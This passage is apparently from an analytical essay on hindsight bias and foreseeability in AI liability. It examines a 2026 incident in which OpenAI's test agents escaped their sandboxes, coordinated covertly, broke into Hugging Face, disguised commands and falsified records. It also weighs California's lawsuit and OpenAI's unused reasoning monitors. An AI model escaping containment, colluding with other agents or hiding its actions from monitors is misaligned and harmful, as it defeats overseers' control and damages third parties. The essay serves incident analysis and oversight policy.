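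The results were encouraging for fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues report that when a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92 percent of the time. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, according to GMagazine, though some were off by a factor of about 10. For most failures whose rates had changed substantially, the simulation was also more accurate than a forecast based on the previous model's record.

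This trial is limited because OpenAI chose the failures, made the forecasts and checked them itself. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (The Daily Pac, 2026) notes that the method also can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. That excludes many of the failures that people are most likely to sue over. For common failures, outsiders could keep their own records using public conversations like those examined in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026).

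### Judges who don't know the outcome

Some legal scholars have proposed splitting negligence trials, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to eliminate hindsight bias completely, but they doubt it's practical. Jurors would guess from the trial itself that something had gone wrong.

An incident investigator could give outside experts the evidence that the developer had on the release date and a list of ten possible failures, only one of which had occurred, and ask how likely each failure was. The experts must not have heard about the incident, so this would be difficult after a famous one.

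The survey about emergent misalignment used a similar design, and its respondents were surprised by results that many people later said they had expected. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that asking experts after an AI failure becomes public is a poor way to learn what they would have predicted.

### Several classes and compulsory reports

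When an evaluator reports results under several reference classes, both sides have less to gain from arguing over any one of them. Freitas-Groff did this for the risk of human extinction, and OpenAI's comparison with the previous model's record is a small example for ordinary failures. The evaluator can still leave out an inconvenient class, so a critic should be able to add one before the results are known. There seems to be no published test of whether courts or regulators make better decisions about AI when they see several rates.

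Compulsory incident reporting makes it harder for a developer to keep bad cases out of the reference class. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both require it, but there is little public evidence yet on whether the reports have improved forecasts. The reports would be more useful if they included exposure counts, which the Code's list omits.

Reporting duties can also discourage a developer from looking for near misses, since each one it finds may become evidence against it. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping near-miss reports confidential and out of lawsuits. But the pharmacy's injured customer might then never see the February report that helps prove notice.

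## Applying the steps to the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Four months later California sued, claiming that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of what its agents did in the weeks before the break-in, so the six steps can be applied to this case, although some important facts are still missing.

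### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that keep its public models from hacking. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet access, but the agents all shared one internal service for installing software.

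The tests began on 7 July and involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in the shared service, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Agents also found a way onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed online. About 700 agents then joined an attack that gave them control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copies of some private data and code.

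OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents were after the test's answers, but METR found that they were mainly searching Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

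Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the next day the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same event.

METR's investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and how well the safeguards worked. A judgment about foreseeability depends on those facts, and OpenAI is the only detailed source for most of them.

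### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how carefully it tests models. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which roughly means an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

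The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

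Foreseeability affects both claims, though it is not a formal element of either in the way it is in negligence. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a public nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. What OpenAI knew about earlier escapes would be the closest equivalent here. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be misleading even if the company believed it. But a judge setting penalties must consider how willful the misconduct was, and reassuring the public about sandboxes looks worse if staff had already seen agents escape them.

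The figure of 80 is little evidence of foreseeability by itself. Calculating a rate would require the number of tests, and showing that OpenAI had notice would require knowing which cases it had discovered by early July. The timing of discovery also matters for the complaint's list of other attacks. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as earlier cases, but the complaint claims only that OpenAI and others have identified them since the Hugging Face attack. Even if they couldn't have warned anyone in July, they can support an order about future testing, because such an order depends on whether the danger continues.

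OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, though courts can find a whole industry careless. But the reply could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a lab should plan for a problem that every lab has. How much it hurts depends on when the labs identified the problem. If they identified it only after July, their experience shows that the failure is common, but not that OpenAI could have known this beforehand.

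### Three descriptions of the failure

| Level | Description | Precautions it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | An agent cheats on a test. | Check how agents get their answers |
| Middle | In a hacking test with reduced safeguards, agents leave their sandbox and break into another organization's computers. | Isolate the agents better, monitor them during the test, and stop it at the first sign of escape |
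| Narrow | About 700 agents that should have been separate organize themselves on a message board and use newly discovered flaws to break into Hugging Face. | The same, plus a separate software service for each agent |

The middle description fits best. The broad one also covers an agent that looks up an answer on a public website, which calls for much weaker precautions. The narrow one includes details that make little difference to what OpenAI should have done, such as the victim's name. But it also includes the group behavior, which suggests one extra precaution and so deserves a separate judgment.

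In its technical report, OpenAI prefers something close to the narrow description. It attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. All three together do sound unlikely. But none of them was rare in these tests:

- **Impossible tasks.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent.
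- **Persistence.** OpenAI had trained the research model that led the attack to be highly persistent, and it gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get.
- **Messages.** Agents had been leaving each other messages through the same service since May.

The ingredients were also connected, so multiplying their three small probabilities would give far too low an estimate. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents with hopeless tasks kept trying, which led them to the board.

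### The dates and the forecasters

OpenAI made at least two decisions that need judging. On 27 June it let a hacking test continue after a security alert, and on 7 July it restarted hacking tests after an outage. The July decision led directly to the attack, so the main question is whether OpenAI, given what it knew or should have known, should have considered the middle-level failure a real possibility on 7 July. The same question applies to outsiders, such as an insurer or Hugging Face itself, but based only on what was public that day.

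OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describe relevant earlier behavior, from before the summer 2026 tests. For May and June, one source is OpenAI's talk at a security conference on 5 August, which disclosed the message board (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the dates from that talk. OpenAI added more in its technical report on 26 August. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. One June case involved Australian health data, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

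Other labs then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic covers four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Evidence for OpenAI on 7 July? | Evidence for outsiders on 7 July? |
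|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, facing a broken hacking task, got into the system that ran the test and obtained the answer | 2024 | September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| A tester asked an early Claude Mythos Preview to escape a sandbox. It reached the internet, then posted its method on public websites, which nobody had requested | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents left each other messages and got onto the internet without permission | May 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Yes | No |
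| OpenAI's agents used strangers' exposed Hugging Face login details | 13 and 26 May | 26 August | Only if it should have found out by then | No |
| OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the shared service | 26 June | 5 August | Yes, from 5 July at the latest | No |
| OpenAI staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | 27 June | 26 August | Yes | No |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | June | September or later | Only if it should have found out by then | No |
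| Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests | Before Anthropic disclosed them | 30 July to 9 September | No | No |
| A Meta model broke into a company during a test | Before Meta confirmed it | August | No | No |
| Google models broke into companies during tests | Before Google confirmed it | September | No | No |

If the cases were sorted only by when they happened, the record for 7 July would include at least five that outsiders could not have known about. The other labs' cases would count against OpenAI only if those labs had privately told OpenAI about them. Anthropic's cases also differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and a set-up error had connected them to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out.

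An internal OpenAI team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, the staff who handled the alert also recognized that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other computers on the network. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July outage were unaware of the board and what it meant. That may be true, but it's a weak excuse, since courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company.

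### Four possible reference classes

| Reference class | Record available by 7 July | What it suggests | Missing exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agent tests | Cheating was common, but mostly through simple shortcuts | An outside break-in is very unlikely in any one run | All labs' test runs |
| Hacking tests with reduced safeguards | The two cases in system cards, but no public break-in at another company | An escape is a real possibility | Runs of such tests |
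| OpenAI's recent models | Repeated escapes and a takeover of the shared service within two months | Another escape is likely, and an outside break-in is a real possibility | OpenAI's runs since May |
| Large groups of agents working together | No public attack, but a message board inside OpenAI | Almost nothing for outsiders, and a warning for OpenAI | How often agents had been able to find each other |

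The class of all agent tests is too mixed. Most tests don't ask the agent to attack anything, so their good record is weak evidence about tests that do. The set-up also matters. OpenAI found that the tendency of agents taking ExploitGym to compromise computers outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI ran this experiment after the attack, so nobody had that figure on 7 July. But developers leave safeguards off in these tests because the safeguards suppress hacking, so the direction of the effect was already known.

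Hacking tests with reduced safeguards are the best reference class for an outsider. In the o1 case, an agent responded to an impossible task by getting into the system around it. In the Mythos Preview case, a model got from a nearly closed sandbox to the internet, although a tester had asked it to try. Neither model broke into another company, and there is no public count of such tests, so this class is evidence that a break-in was a real possibility but can't be used to estimate a rate.

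The missing rate matters less when a test includes many agents. Suppose OpenAI tested 20,000 agents, and a new agent breaks in at one of the two invented rates used earlier. At 1 break-in in 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one is about 86 percent if the runs are independent. At 1 in 200, OpenAI should expect about 100 break-ins. A developer planning a test this large should therefore prepare for a break-in at either rate, and could ignore the possibility only with good evidence that the rate was far below 1 in 20,000.

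OpenAI's recent models are the best reference class for OpenAI. They were using the same service, and the agents that took it over in June were taking the same test. OpenAI could object that by 6 July it had blocked the route they used, removed the shared login details, and limited what agents could ask the service to do. Those improvements justify giving the earlier record somewhat less weight. But agents had used one flaw to reach the internet in May and a different one to take control of the service in June. Fixing both flaws did not change the agents' tendency to look for them. Training may even have strengthened that tendency, because the research model was partly trained while agents could use the message board and the internet. The record therefore gave OpenAI reason to expect another escape, though it could not have predicted which flaw the agents would use.

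A break-in at another company was harder to foresee than an escape. The strongest evidence for it is that agents had used other people's Hugging Face login details in May, once to create a repository (a storage space for files) under someone else's account. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack, but the behavior was very close to the first stage of that attack, and against the same company. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether anyone there had noticed it by July. Even without that evidence, a forecaster at OpenAI knew that agents trained to attack software had repeatedly reached the internet when given tasks they couldn't solve, and could reasonably have expected that one of them might attack something there.

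Outsiders had almost no past cases involving large groups of agents to compare with the attack. OpenAI said it was the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorization, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known attack of its kind by an autonomous system. Controlled experiments like Vaid's, in which cheating spread between teammates, can provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI had more evidence than outsiders because it had a message board to study.

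The 700 attackers shouldn't count as 700 independent failures. Of the 533 agents that METR found on the board in the period around the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Once some agents had shown that an attack was possible, the others mostly followed. Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents gives a rate of up to a few percent, but that rate would be misleading for agents that really are isolated. Counting tests instead of agents gives one disaster and an unknown number of tests without one.

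### What had no precedent

Several features of the attack were new. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that one of the investigators misjudged at the start: the number of agents, the amount of secret messaging, the motive, the agents' willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to falsify records of what they had done. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. In the typical public case six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers.

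Cotra's surprise is useful evidence because hindsight usually makes events seem more predictable. When the investigation began, OpenAI had already announced the break-in, yet Cotra, an expert on AI risk, still pictured a few agents escaping separately. An outsider on 7 July, who didn't even know there would be a break-in, could hardly have predicted an organized group of hundreds.

But these features explain the size of the attack better than why it happened at all. According to METR, the same agent found the working Hugging Face login details and, a day later, the first way to extract private information from the company's servers. It was already part of the group and may have relied on what others had learned, so it might not have managed this alone. Still, better isolation and monitoring would have been worthwhile against even one such agent, so the lack of a precedent for 700 agents isn't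 a good reason to have omitted these protections.

### The verdict on OpenAI

At the middle level, the failure was foreseeable to OpenAI on 7 July. Another escape was probable given what had happened in May and June, and a break-in at another organization was a real possibility, although the published evidence doesn't support a numerical probability.

OpenAI should also have acted on it, because the precautions were modest compared with the possible harm. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using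 what it learned from the attack. But monitors that worked half as well would have been worth turning on for a test in which agents had taken over a shared service less than two weeks before.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. By then staff knew about the message board, and agents had already left their sandboxes once. But the takeover of the service had happened only the day before, and OpenAI didn't find clear evidence of it until 5 July. There was enough evidence to justify pausing the test until someone understood what the agents were doing, but less evidence that they would attack another company.

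*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the break-in as a case of missed warnings, and OpenAI partly agrees. On the same day, OpenAI wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response and in its technical report that they "could have". Only the first wording admits a mistake. OpenAI made both statements "with the benefit of hindsight", so they are weaker evidence than the records from May and June.

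At the narrow level, OpenAI probably could not have foreseen what happened. It had reason to expect agents to exchange tips and tools, because they had been doing so for weeks. It had much less reason to expect hundreds of them to divide up the work, recruit each other and run a campaign for days. California's word "entirely" therefore goes too far if it covers the attack's form and scale. OpenAI's description of the attack as rare and unexpected is fair for those aspects, but it does not excuse the decision to restart the tests without monitoring.

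### The verdict on outsiders

An informed outsider on 7 July should have considered it a real possibility that some lab's agent would escape during a hacking test, given the two system cards and the long record of cheating. Predicting that OpenAI's agents in particular would break into another company that month would have required facts that only OpenAI had, such as the shared service, the earlier escapes and the missing monitors.

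Hugging Face had good reason to prepare for attacks by people using AI, and it detected this attack itself. It could not have known that a rival lab's test was about to turn into an attack on its servers, or that OpenAI's agents had already used its customers' login details. An insurer that priced OpenAI's liability cover on 7 July could reasonably have missed the danger too, unless it had requested and received records of earlier tests.

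That changed within weeks. OpenAI's first statement on 21 July gave every lab notice that agents could do this. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed cases of their own. A developer whose agents break into another company during a hacking test today can't call this general kind of failure unforeseeable. An insurer renewing that developer's cover should ask how the developer isolates and monitors such tests.

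### Facts that could change the verdicts

Several facts that OpenAI has not published, or that California says it has withheld, would matter a great deal:

- **How many similar alerts there were.** If the security team received hundreds of alerts a week that looked like the one on 27 June, letting the test continue was more excusable. If such alerts were rare, it was less so.
- **What the team that saw the May activity reported, and to whom.** A written warning to managers would greatly strengthen California's case. If the team saw only one agent do something odd, the warning was weaker.
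- **How many runs OpenAI had carried out since May.** The more there were, the less probable the July attack would look, although the size of the test would still matter.
- **The dates of the 80 losses of control.** If OpenAI knew of many of them before 7 July, especially any that reached other organizations, a break-in was probable and not just a real possibility. If it found most of them while investigating afterwards, they add little.
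- **Why the monitors were off.** OpenAI may have had a technical reason, or nobody may have thought about it. If someone proposed turning them on and a manager refused in order to save time or money, OpenAI would look much more careless.
- **What the labs told each other.** If Anthropic, Google or Meta had privately warned OpenAI about their own cases before July, those cases would move into OpenAI's record. They would also count against whichever lab already knew about them and kept running similar tests.
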